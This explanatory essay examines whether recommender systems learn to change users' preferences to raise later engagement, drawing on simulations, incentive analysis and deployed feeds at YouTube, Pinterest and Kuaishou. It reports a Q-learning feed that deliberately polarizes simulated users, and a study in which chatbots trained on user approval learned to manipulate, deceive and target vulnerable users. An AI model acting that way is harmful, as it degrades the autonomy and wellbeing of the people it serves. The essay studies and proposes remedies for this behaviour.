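The first term on the right measures how poorly the candidate fits users as they are now, and ordinary learning reduces it. The term in brackets is what the company gains or loses because the candidate changes the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing this term steering. Retraining targets only the first term, because the company has data only from the model it has deployed. An A/B test deploys the candidate to some users and measures the sum of the two terms.

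For example, version 1 of a feed might get 30 clicks per 100 posts from today's users, and version 2 might get 29. After two weeks, people with version 2 open the app on 5.1 days a week instead of 5.0, because it has drawn them into ongoing arguments. Training a ranker on clicks would favor version 1, but a company testing for return visits would choose version 2, even though both versions could be entirely myopic. Facebook made this kind of choice when it chose a weaker classifier to keep people opening the app.

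People also return to a feed because it is better, so a test that rewards return visits selects for steering only when steering is what brings them back. The test result doesn't show why they returned. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) points to another explanation. If a feed rarely shows someone cooking videos, it learns little about whether that person would like them. A temporary change that shows more of them produces new data, and the feed may keep showing them after the change ends, even though the user might have liked cooking all along.

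A/B testing selects much more weakly than PBT. Choosing the better of two versions gives at most one bit of information, and choosing the best of 1,000 gives about ten. A company that finished 500 two-way tests in a year would get at most 500 bits, spread across everything from button colors to ranking weights. PBT can select from a whole population after every few steps, and it copies the learned parameters themselves. Krueger and colleagues say this gives it more control over the outcome than most outer loops have. An A/B test often compares values of a setting, such as the weight on replies, and the ranking model keeps retraining afterwards. Engineers also propose most of the versions, so a test can select a way of changing users only if one of those versions happens to change them that way.

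A/B tests are stronger than PBT in one respect, because a company can run a test for weeks, long enough for habits to form, while PBT scored the simulated news recommenders every ten steps. Choosing new random groups for each test would work somewhat like context swapping, because the next version would get users whom the last one had changed. Changes in users that raise engagement within a single test would still count in a version's favor.

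A/B tests could therefore plausibly select blunt ways of changing people, such as a high weight on replies that makes users more argumentative. They are much less likely to find a particular sequence of videos that draws one kind of user into a new interest, because that would require searching far more possibilities than 500 bits could cover.

The gain from steering also depends on how much influence the company has. *Performative Power* (2022) showed that a firm with little ability to move its users can't do better than ordinary supervised learning, while a firm with a lot of influence profits from steering. Monopoly and personalization increase this influence, and competition reduces it. In a simple model described by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, two rival services that are perfect substitutes are enough to eliminate the influence. They also cite a web search experiment in which consistently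 ranking a site lower altered traffic to the top position by as much as 66 percent. That is a large effect on clicks, but it doesn't show that anyone's tastes changed.

### Where the choice of means lies

When an outer loop selects myopic learners that change their users, Kenton and colleagues' test can help identify which part of the system is choosing the means. The test cuts a causal link and checks whether the system adapts. In the prisoner's dilemma, it shows fairly clearly that the whole process, learners and selection together, uses cooperation as a means. If cooperating no longer raised the next reward, PBT would stop favoring cooperators, but the individual learner's training would not change because it never took the next reward into account.

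The learners' behavior after selection ends fits this reading. A cooperator that kept training alone with γ = 0 would gradually return to defecting, because defecting always earns more at the current step. If its engineers froze it instead, it would keep cooperating, but only because an earlier process had selected it for that behavior, as with the thermostat.

For a feed, the whole process usually includes people. Staff at Facebook or YouTube decide that return visits matter, set the length of a test and approve the winner, which supports the view that the company is the agent. But they may not know why a version won. In the example with the running arguments, the staff might see only that version 2 had more return visits, and nobody would have decided to make users argue. If the company automated the tuning, there might be no person involved at that stage.

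An auditor who confirms that a ranking model has a discount factor of zero has therefore checked only the inner part of the process. They also need to know which results the company uses to pick the winner of a test, how long the tests run, and whether the winning versions still win among users who haven't already spent weeks with them.

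## Whether far-sighted learners change users as a means

Training a ranking model with a discount factor above zero credits each recommendation with later clicks, so the model can be rewarded for changing people even without an outer loop. Whether it learns to change them depends on how recommendations, opinions and clicks affect one another. Researchers have studied this with causal diagrams and simulated users.

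### A path through the user's opinions

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem, with arrows showing what affects what. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to work out from the arrows alone which parts of its environment an agent could have an incentive to observe and which to control.

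Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, drew such a diagram for a media recommender. In the simplest version, a recommendation changes the record of what the user has seen and clicked on, and the record determines the reward. This version leaves something out. Suppose Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs another circle, for opinions that the record doesn't capture. Since reading can alter opinions, an arrow also leads from each recommendation to the user's later opinions, which creates this path:

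recommendation → user's later opinions → later clicks → later reward

An agent can have an instrumental control incentive over anything on a path from its decision to its reward. In a feed, that includes the clicks, which the designers want the system to influence, and the user's opinions.

The path shows only that the incentive is possible. The recommender has an instrumental goal only if it can change the opinions and the change raises its expected reward. If a reader would click equally often whatever their politics, changing their politics would not raise that reward.

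A myopic learner has no incentive to control users' later opinions, because no causal path runs through those opinions to the immediate reward it maximizes. An A/B test for return visits restores such a path, because the company's choice of version affects users' opinions, which in turn affect the number of visits.

### Learnable and exploited tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for a recommender's learned policy of changing a user's opinions because this raises later engagement. User tampering is *learnable* if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's opinions at some point. The recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect users' later preferences.

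The definition of exploitation lets researchers test the choice of means by training the same algorithm in both worlds and comparing the results. This resembles Kenton and colleagues' test of cutting a causal link. By this definition, the far-sighted learner in the cricket example exploits user tampering, and the myopic one doesn't.

Taken literally, though, the definition also covers a myopic learner that only adapts to users who have changed. Suppose a user clicks on item C with probability 0.41 and on item A with probability 0.40, and each showing of A raises A's probability by 0.02. If the user has already seen A once in a random trial, the learner shows A again, because A's probability is now 0.42. If seeing A had no effect, the learner would show C instead. The two policies differ, although the learner has no instrumental goal.

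A stricter test would compare the two policies only on users whom the feed hasn't yet changed. If the policies differ on those users, adaptation can't explain the difference.

### A recommender that polarizes its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans then built a simulation to see whether a standard learner would exploit tampering. The feed makes 30 recommendations to one user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A click earns a reward of 1. These are the users' initial probabilities of clicking on each source:

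| User | Left-wing | Centrist | Right-wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the simulation multiplies that user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that is above 1 on average. The same happens in reverse to right-wing users, but centrists are not affected this way. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the idea from research that found people sometimes become more polarized after heavy exposure to the other side. They capped the click probabilities at 0.75 so that nobody would click on everything.

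The learner was a Q-learning algorithm with a discount factor of 0.999. Its only inputs were six counts: how many posts the user had received from each source, and how many of those the user had clicked on. It had no access to the user's opinions. The researchers stored its estimates in a table rather than a neural network, because this form of Q-learning provably converges on the best policy. After training, they ran 10,000 episodes with each user and recorded what the feed recommended at each step.

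With left-wing users, the learned policy went through three phases:

1. During roughly the first quarter of the episode, it mostly recommended centrist and left-wing posts, and the responses revealed what kind of user it had.
2. During the second quarter, it mostly recommended right-wing posts, although these users seldom clicked on them.
3. During the second half, it mostly recommended left-wing posts, which the users now clicked on more often.

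Right-wing users got the reverse pattern, while the centrist user got recommendations that closely followed their initial preferences. The same phases appeared when the learner was tested on new users not included in its training, including one who started with a probability of 0.5 for left-wing posts and 0.05 for the others.

The learner might instead have given up early clicks to gather information. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which the optimal recommendation earns less immediately than the myopic one but reveals more about which type of user has arrived. That could explain the opening phase of Kasirzadeh and Evans's policy. It explains the right-wing phase poorly, because by then the recommendations already differed according to the user's side. The feed also did not go through a phase of unpopular posts with the centrist,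 the one user whom such posts couldn't polarize. Kasirzadeh and Evans don't report training the comparison policy that their definition calls for, but without the polarizing effect, a long run of right-wing posts would only have lost clicks.

A calculation shows why the strategy is worthwhile. Suppose the polarizing factor is always 1.1 (an invented value) and the feed has already identified its user as the strong left one. It shows 30 posts in total, starting with some right-wing posts and filling the rest with left-wing ones.

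| Right-wing posts shown first | Later probability of a click on left-wing posts | Expected clicks in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 12.9 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 15.6 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 18.0 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 16.0 |

The best plan is to show seven right-wing posts, about a quarter of the episode, and stop when the user reaches the cap. If the factor were below about 1.026, even one right-wing post would lose more clicks than it gained. The threshold would fall to about 1.0025 with 300 recommendations instead of 30, because the feed would have more time to gain clicks from the change.

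This arithmetic depends on an effect that the researchers built into the simulation. Opposing posts always push the user in the same direction on average, the change never fades, and nothing outside the feed influences the user. Under those conditions, a learner that converges on the best policy was bound to find tampering if tampering earned enough reward. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary Q-learning can learn to change people as a means without any special incentive, but it doesn't show how often that would be possible with real people. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their environment as highly abstracted, and they left open whether deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, would find the same policy.

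Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with a crude baseline, which recommended at random for the first ten steps and then stuck with whichever source had the highest average reward so far. The baseline's rewards were similar, which they find worrying because the learner kept converging on the harmful policy when a less harmful one would have done nearly as well. But the comparison also suggests that deliberate polarization added little reward, which fits Freitas-Groff's doubt about whether changing people is worthwhile for a feed. The baseline also caused some polarization, since a left-wing user would have seen about three right-wing posts during its random phase. Some of its reward therefore came from users whose views had shifted, so its score doesn't show how much reward a feed would get if it left people alone.

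A designer could also make changing users the explicit goal. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) trained learners with rewards meant to encourage manipulation, including one for polarizing users and another for depolarizing them. The designer of such a system chooses the change, whereas Kasirzadeh and Evans rewarded only clicks.

### Predicting how a new feed would change people

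Kasirzadeh and Evans knew how their simulated users would react because they had written the rule for it. A company doesn't know how real people will react. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate those reactions from the company's existing logs before it releases a new feed.

The method has four steps:

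1. The company collects records of the lists each user saw and the items they chose.
2. It trains a neural network to take a user's history and produce a probability distribution over what that user wants now.
3. A formula for how people choose converts those estimated preferences into a prediction of the next choice. The network learns by comparing this prediction with the actual choice.
4. To try out a new feed, the company lets it pick a list for a simulated user, draws a choice from the predicted probabilities, adds both to the history and repeats.

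In the experiments, preferences and items were directions on a circle. An item's engagement value was highest when it pointed the same way as the user's preferences. The choice formula was:

P(user picks x) ∝ (share of x in the list) × exp(β x·u)

Here u is the user's preference, x·u is the engagement value of item x, and β measures how consistently the user picks what suits them. The company has to supply this formula, because the logs contain only choices, and many combinations of preferences and ways of choosing could have produced them. The method still worked reasonably well with a somewhat wrong value of β.

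Predicting a shift doesn't settle whether it is bad. Carroll and colleagues list a few "safe shifts" that they trust not to be very harmful and treat large departures from them as suspect, without defining bad shifts directly. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another is the change that would have occurred with a feed that picked items at random, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. They measure the departure by estimating how engaging the items the user chose under the new feed would have been to the same person with the "safe" preferences. For example, if a feed shifts someone's interest from gardening to gambling, they may engage heavily with gambling items that they would have found dull with their original preferences.

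The researchers tested this on simulated users who tended to adopt preferences that their feed would satisfy. All the users' preferences started around 130° on the circle. Users chose more consistently when their preferences were near 80°, and much more consistently near 270°, so a feed could get more engagement from them there. With a random feed, preferences drifted mostly toward 80°, the nearer of the two. A policy trained by RL with γ = 0.99 drove them to 270°. A myopic policy, trained the same way but with γ = 0, also pushed them toward 270°, but less strongly.

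These are the total scores, which the paper rounds separately:

| Policy | Engagement by the preferences users came to have | By their initial preferences | By the preferences they would have had with a random feed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| RL with a penalty for unsafe shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

On a sum that gives engagement and each kind of safety equal weight, the RL policy scores 35 percent lower than the myopic one, which scores 40 percent lower than the penalized policy. These percentages don't measure how much each policy manipulates users, and different weights would change them. The researchers also trained the penalized policy to maximize this sum, so its high score shows that the training worked but doesn't independently confirm that users were better off.

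The comparison between the RL and myopic policies is more informative about agency. Only the discount factor differed, so the additional shift came from counting later rewards. The RL policy also moved people to where they were most predictable, which directly demonstrates Russell's claim. But the researchers say they chose a setting in which an RL system would act on its incentive to manipulate, so the size of the difference is weak evidence about real feeds.

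Their results also show a risk in auditing a feed this way. When they trained an ordinary RL policy entirely inside the learned simulation, the policy's true sum was 3.36, but the learned model estimated it at 7.17. The model still ranked the penalized policy well above the unpenalized one, so a company could use such a model to choose between two feeds. But an auditor who relied on its absolute numbers would have badly underestimated the shift.

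### More realistic simulated users

Since 2024, many researchers have simulated users with language models instead of hand-written rules. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), each simulated user starts with a profile drawn from a real person's history and has a second profile that changes with the recommendations. The language model periodically revises the second profile based on a memory of the user's recent and older choices. The user can develop new interests without losing the old ones, which is more lifelike than a rule that multiplies a click probability by 1.1.

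It is less clear that users simulated by language models change as people do. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) cites evidence that language models can reproduce some patterns in human survey responses. But surveys measure what people think at one moment, while tampering depends on how they would respond to a month of particular posts. A language model might portray a socialist and a conservative convincingly but be quite wrong about how a person changes from one to the other.

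Other simulators use real viewing data. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) compares several RL recommenders on users modeled from two datasets, KuaiRand and KuaiRec, and measures satisfaction and how much the content narrows. Sessions last at most 20 interactions, which is long enough to find a strategy like showing the cricket introduction, which is rewarded from the third step, but much too short for a change that raises click rates by a tenth of a percentage point.

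The kind of learner matters as much as the realism of the users. *PolicySim* (2026) trains language models to act as social media users and uses a contextual bandit to tune a platform's interventions. Since a bandit chooses each action for its immediate reward, the study is a better test of how platforms might select policies than of whether a far-sighted learner would change people.

Evidence that a learner can single out susceptible people comes from chatbots rather than feeds. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) used RL to train language models on approval from simulated users, such as a thumbs-up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Approval can be an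 immediate reward, so this doesn't show that the models changed people for the sake of later gains. Averages can hide this kind of targeting. If a feed raised the click rate of 2 percent of its users by 50 percentage points and didn't change anyone else's, the overall rate would rise by only one point.

A researcher could fairly easily run the comparison in Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition in a simulator with changeable user profiles, by freezing the profiles for one of the two training runs. The result would still depend on how realistically the profiles change, but nobody would have to write a particular polarizing effect into the simulator.

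### Shortening the horizon

The most obvious remedy is to make the learner look fewer steps ahead. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains why this helps only partly. In its main example, a feed can expose a user to conspiracy theories. The user hates the first exposure, which earns a reward of −100, but becomes a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at +100. The total reward is 0 after two exposures and positive only from the third, so a system that looks one or two steps ahead has no reason to start.

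Carroll and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a feed that plans far enough ahead always gains by changing a user's preferences. Their proof covers a user who has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the original set. If the feed can earn a higher average reward from the changed user over the long run, any reward it loses at first eventually becomes negligible. This answers Freitas-Groff's objection that the gain may be too small, but only for changes that last. If someone loses interest in conspiracy theories after a month, the feed may never recover the reward it gave up to get them interested.

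Shortening the horizon can also make things worse. A myopic feed shows clickbait because it gets more clicks now, even though it makes people distrust the feed later. A far-sighted feed learns that clickbait reduces clicks overall. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence users.

They use "incentive" more broadly than in "instrumental control incentive". They say an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy changes how the user's preferences develop, compared with doing nothing, even if the change is only a side effect. The myopic feed has such an incentive because its best policy is to show clickbait, which makes people distrustful, but it gains nothing from the distrust. So their finding that myopic systems can have incentives for influence is compatible with the critics' claim that these systems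 don't choose means.

### Removing the path from the calculation

Another remedy keeps the long horizon but stops counting any reward the feed earns by changing the user. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world "delicate" if designers can't easily write down what they want for it and deliberate action can easily harm it. Political beliefs are one of their examples. They train the system only on the effects its action has on reward that don't pass through the delicate part.

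Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. Their method calculates the reward for each action as if the person would stay on the path whatever the agent did. Pushing then gains nothing, and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, so it can respond to a change it has no incentive to cause.

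The same calculation applies to the cricket feed. With γ = 0.9, showing the introduction first is worth 5.5 discounted clicks, because the chance of a click on the highlights rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Holding that chance at 0.4 reduces the value to 0.1 + 9 × 0.4 = 3.7, less than the 4.0 from showing highlights every time. The feed therefore shows the highlights and gives up the extra clicks, even if the user would have been delighted to discover cricket.

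To apply this to real people, a company has to know how their preferences would have developed if the feed had acted differently. Experiments generally can't show this when effects unfold over several steps, so the company needs a simulation or strong assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three baselines: how preferences would develop under a trusted policy, a rule for how they usually develop, or the assumption that they don't change.

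They tested all three on the simulated news site from Krueger and colleagues' experiments. They changed the score the outer loop used to choose which recommenders to copy, so that a recommender got no credit for changing its readers' interests. Preferences drifted more slowly, accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15 percent longer. But the recommenders were myopic, so this shows that the method can repair an outer loop and is only indirect evidence about far-sighted learners.

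Preferences also drifted under a random recommender, because the simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say their method provides safety only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it seldom do harm. They suggest political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions. But these beliefs would not be stable if the posts that interest someone most would also radicalize them.

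Remedies from research on other kinds of tampering don't transfer easily to feeds. Some require that the hidden factor the designers want to protect has no effect on what the system observes next. In a feed, that factor is the user's opinions, and Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that click records are useful because opinions affect them. Rewarding the feed according to a fixed model of the user's original tastes avoids this problem, but the model becomes outdated. If a user became interested in politics on their own, the feed would keep showing them few political posts.

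### Whose preferences should count

In the 2022 experiments, penalizing shifts reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 percent. The researchers call this a slight reduction, but few companies would consider it slight, especially since the penalized policy also got less engagement than the plain myopic one. A penalty also requires somebody to decide which shifts are safe. Carroll and colleagues took up that problem in 2024, comparing eight objectives for a system whose users can change, and found a flaw in each.

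| What the system maximizes | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction by the user's preferences at each moment | Rewards converting people, as with the conspiracy theories |
| Satisfaction by the user's final preferences | Ignores any objection the user had before the change |
| Satisfaction by the user's initial preferences | Can lock people into views they would have outgrown |
| Satisfaction by the preferences the user would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people develop beyond that |
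| Satisfaction at each moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
| The next reward only | Still permits clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Satisfaction by one "correct" set of preferences | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Results that no possible set of preferences ranks below doing nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

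Serving people's initial preferences can even push them away from those preferences. In one of the paper's examples, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to become one, and he turns out to hate the life.

The last objective in the table is the most cautious. It allows a language course to change its students if they would approve both before and after. For the conspiracy theories, it allows only inaction, because the original user and the converted one want opposite things. Much political content probably has the same problem, so a feed that strictly followed this rule might have to stop recommending that content.

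Users can protect themselves to some extent. In a model from *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), people who gradually click less keep their opinions from drifting in the long run, but they consume less content they would have enjoyed. This suits people who care a good deal about keeping their original opinions.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a compromise called bounded influence, which limits how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences within a given period. The company would compare the user's expected preferences under its feed with those under a baseline and add up the differences over time. The limit would allow some discovery and growth, and would restrain side effects as well as deliberate changes. But a far-sighted learner would still have an incentive to change users, and would do best by shifting each one as far as the limit allows,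 in whichever direction brings in the most clicks.

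## How far ahead deployed feeds look

The simulated learners that changed their users were trained to count rewards well into the future. Engineers at YouTube, Pinterest and the Chinese short-video service Kuaishou have published papers showing that some real feeds also train on later rewards, though usually ones that arrive within hours or days. Some systems learn a long-run value for each item, some predict a particular later event, such as a return to a saved post, and a few compare whole lists before showing one.

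### YouTube's early experiments

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) described a YouTube recommender trained with REINFORCE to choose among millions of videos. The total reward for each recommendation covered a period of 4 to 10 hours, so it could include what the user watched later that evening, but not extra viewing a month later caused by a change in taste.

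The recommender learned from records of what earlier versions of YouTube had shown, and this can bias it toward whatever those versions favored. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten items whose rewards run from 1 to 10, in a case where the old system mostly showed the worst ones. Without a correction, the learner picks each item in proportion to its reward times how often the old system showed it, so it settles on mediocre items. The remedy is to multiply the weight of each recorded recommendation by

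π(a | s) / β(a | s)

where π is the probability that the new policy would recommend video a to a user in state s, and β is the probability that the old system did. In a live test, this correction nearly tripled the share of nominations that went to videos outside the old system's favorites. People watched 0.53 percent more videos, but their total watch time didn't change significantly. A further correction, which allowed for the fact that YouTube shows many videos at once, raised watch time by 0.85 percent.

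These gains are weak evidence about how far ahead the recommender looked. In each experiment, both groups had recommenders with the same reward, so the tests compared ways of handling the data rather than long and short horizons. The recommender was also one of many that nominated videos, and a separate ranking model scored the nominations before users saw them. According to a paper published the following year, YouTube's ranking model was myopic.

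The system became notorious because of a remark by Minmin Chen, the paper's first author, at a conference in February 2019. Chen said that YouTube could "lead the users towards a different state" instead of recommending familiar content. The *New York Times* quoted the remark in an article about Caleb Cain, a young man who had drifted into and out of far-right politics on YouTube. Ditum (2019) found the remark sinister in *How YouTube’s algorithms to keep us watching are helping to radicalise viewers*.

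But "state" is also a technical term. In Chen's system it meant a list of numbers summarizing the user's history, updated after each event, so almost any video would lead a user to a different state. The contrast with familiar content suggests that YouTube wanted to broaden what people watched. If the purpose of broadening tastes was to increase later viewing, that would be a choice of means. But the live tests measured viewing, not taste, and a reward that covers at most ten hours gives a learner no credit for a political conversion that increases viewing only after weeks.

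*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) tested the horizon more cleanly, using a method called SlateQ. The researchers replaced the prediction of immediate engagement in YouTube's ranking model with an estimate of cumulative engagement over an unspecified number of days. They kept the network's structure, its inputs and the other predictions in the ranking formula the same.

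To learn such estimates, SlateQ has to deal with the number of possible pages. Choosing just 3 videos from 20 gives 1,140 combinations, and YouTube's ranker had around a thousand candidates. The method assumes that a user picks at most one video from a page, which allows it to calculate the value of page A from the values of single videos:

Q(s, A) = Σ P(i | s, A) Q(s, i), summed over the videos i on the page

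P is the probability that the user picks video i, and Q(s, i) is the long-run engagement that follows if they do. When a user clicks on a video, the training target for Q(s, i) is the immediate engagement plus the discounted estimated value of the page the user sees on the next visit. The discount depends on the time between visits. For example, if γ is 0.9 per day, a visit three days later counts for 73 percent as much as an immediate one.

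For three weeks, a small fraction of YouTube's users got the far-sighted ranker. They spent significantly more time engaged per session than users with the myopic ranker, although Ie and colleagues show the size of the increase only in a chart. This is good evidence that lengthening the horizon raised engagement on a real service, but it doesn't show how. In the researchers' simulation, the far-sighted learner did better by recommending higher-quality items, which made sessions longer. Real users might have stayed for the same reason, or because the ranker had got them interested in something new.

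Other companies also tried longer horizons. Facebook used its RL platform, Horizon, for notifications, and Spotify optimized podcast recommendations for listening over several months. Meta later applied temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, to a recommender in which items compete in an auction.

### Learned long-run value in newer systems

In *RecoMind*, Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a video recommender at Pinterest with deep Q-learning. Exploring on real people would have meant showing them bad recommendations, so they built a simulator from an existing model that predicted a user's response to the next video. The recommender chose a video, the simulator predicted whether the user would watch, save or hide the video, or leave, and the session continued with that response added to the user's history.

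The recommender is trained on simulated futures. When a person opens the app, it estimates the long-run value of each candidate and shows the one with the highest estimate, without simulating anything.

In a live test on 40 million users, this recommender increased the number of videos watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81 percent. Saves rose by 3.69 percent, and sessions with at least ten interactions rose by 4.71 percent. These are very large gains for a large platform, but the ranker it was tested against sorted videos only by the predicted chance of a save. A ranker that also weighted predicted watching, as commercial feeds commonly do, might have closed much of the gap.

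RecoMind's horizon is also short. Its discount factor is 0.75, so a reward ten videos later counts for less than 6 percent of an immediate one, and rewards after the session ends don't count. In the cricket example, showing the introduction first yields a higher discounted reward at any discount factor above 0.6. RecoMind could learn to show it first if the simulator predicted that the introduction would make the highlights more appealing within the session. It would get no additional reward if the introduction also led the user to watch more cricket next month.

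Kuaishou's engineers aimed much further ahead by estimating the long-run value of each viewer-author pair (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*). The rewards are clicks, sustained views, follows and gifts, and the learner adjusts the ranking scores of the author's items accordingly. Only about 1 in 10,000 training examples includes a gift, so the model uses the more common responses to help it learn about the rare ones.

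Weeks may pass before a viewer encounters the same author again, and by then Kuaishou's shortened logs may no longer contain the earlier interaction. The engineers could link consecutive interactions only 47 percent of the time, so they trained another model to predict what the viewer's next encounter with the author would look like. Li and colleagues say this model only fills gaps in the training data, although a planner could use such a model to compare possible futures.

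Their objective is closer to Russell's worry than anything in the YouTube papers. The engineers want viewers to progress from clicking to following to giving gifts, and they describe the goal as strengthening the "mutual stickiness" of viewer and author. A feed that promotes an author now because the viewer will become a generous follower later is choosing a means to an end. It may not be changing the viewer's taste, though, because the viewer may have found an author they would always have liked. Li and colleagues report higher user satisfaction and higher profits in live tests, but both results could come either from changing viewers' tastes or from matching viewers with authors who already suited them.

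### Predicting an event that stands in for retention

Because return visits are hard to trace to particular posts, Pinterest uses surrogate rewards, which are earlier and more common events that predict retention. In *Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025), the main surrogate is a user saving a post and opening it again within a week, which happens with about 9 percent of saves. The ranking model predicts the chance of this for each candidate post and includes the prediction in the weighted sum, alongside those for clicks and saves.

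The engineers chose this event partly because people who went back to a saved post sooner were active on more days over the following month. They acknowledge that this may be because active people simply go back sooner. The live test, which ran for two months and covered 24 million users, is stronger evidence. The new ranking increased the number of active users by 0.1 percent, and Pinterest then deployed it on its page of related posts, which serves more than 500 million people.

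This model makes a one-step prediction, but the event it predicts can be six days away. A discount factor of zero therefore doesn't guarantee that a ranker ignores the future. Suppose engineers trained an ordinary predictor for the cricket feed to predict total clicks over the current step and the next two, using records in which the feed went on to show highlights. It would predict 1.3 clicks for showing the introduction now and 1.2 for showing the highlights, so it would put the introduction first. An ordinary predictor can choose a post as a means to a later benefit if its label includes that benefit. Pinterest's label, however, covers only the saved post and gives that post no credit for making other posts more appealing.

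Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*. When a Pinterest user opens a post, the app offers related posts, and many people keep going from one to the next. The new reward credits the first post with the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow in the session, counting later ones less. The ranking models learn to predict such rewards by supervised learning, which the researchers consider easier to train and deploy than REINFORCE. In live tests, this reward increased weekly active users by about 0.1 percent.

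To find good surrogates, the engineers looked at people who used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4 percent of them then became active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Saving posts and exploring a subject in depth tended to precede this change, while superficial browsing across many subjects did not, once the analysis adjusted for how much people had seen. The forecasts were only moderately accurate, scoring 0.65 to 0.70 on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

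Pinterest also has an outer loop that selects for retention. An automated tuning program sets the weights outside the ranking model, and engineers then test the results for weeks. They once added a penalty for posts that people close within a second. The home feed's overall numbers improved, but longer measurement showed that less active users were engaging and returning less. The engineers lowered the threshold for those users to half a second, retuned the weights and ran a month-long test, in which the trend in active users was positive among both less active and more active users. Staff, software and experiments together, rather than any single ranking model, changed the feed because of its effect on return visits.

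Another of Pinterest's rewards favors posts outside a user's established interests. If someone engages with such a post, the example counts double in training. In a live test, the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of content rose by 0.18 percent. Of all these experiments, this one came closest to measuring a change in users' interests, and here the engineers said they wanted that change. But people may have engaged with more kinds of content only because the feed showed them more kinds. It would help to put both groups in the same environment afterwards, as Freitas-Groff suggests.

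### Comparing whole lists before showing one

Kuaishou's main feed comes closer to planning. For each request, one part of the system proposes about 70 ordered lists from 60 candidate videos, and another part scores the lists and picks the best. Pu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SWIM*, improved the scoring. Their formula is:

value of a list = S₁r₁ + S₂r₂ + S₃r₃ + …

Here r is the expected reward, such as watch time, from the video at each position, and S is the probability that the user reaches that position.

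Suppose the average viewer watches video X for 30 seconds, and 70 percent then continue to the next video. They watch video Y for 25 seconds, and 95 percent continue. Showing X first gives an expected 30 + 0.70 × 25 = 47.5 seconds, while showing Y first gives 25 + 0.95 × 30 = 53.5 seconds. The system would show Y first, giving up five seconds on the first video for a longer expected total.

This is planning in the strict sense, though of a very limited kind. The lists in the offline tests had six videos, and the system compares 70 of the about 36 billion ordered lists of six that can be made from 60 videos. Training uses data from whole sessions, but when the feed chooses a list, it scores only that list and doesn't add the value of any later ones. The model predicts whether people will keep watching, which they might do without any change in what they want.

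Pu and colleagues tested the new scoring for a week on 5 percent of Kuaishou's traffic. Time in the app rose by 0.351 percent, and a seven-day retention measure rose by 0.048 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.09. The control group's feed already compared lists using an older scoring model, so the test doesn't show what planning itself contributes.

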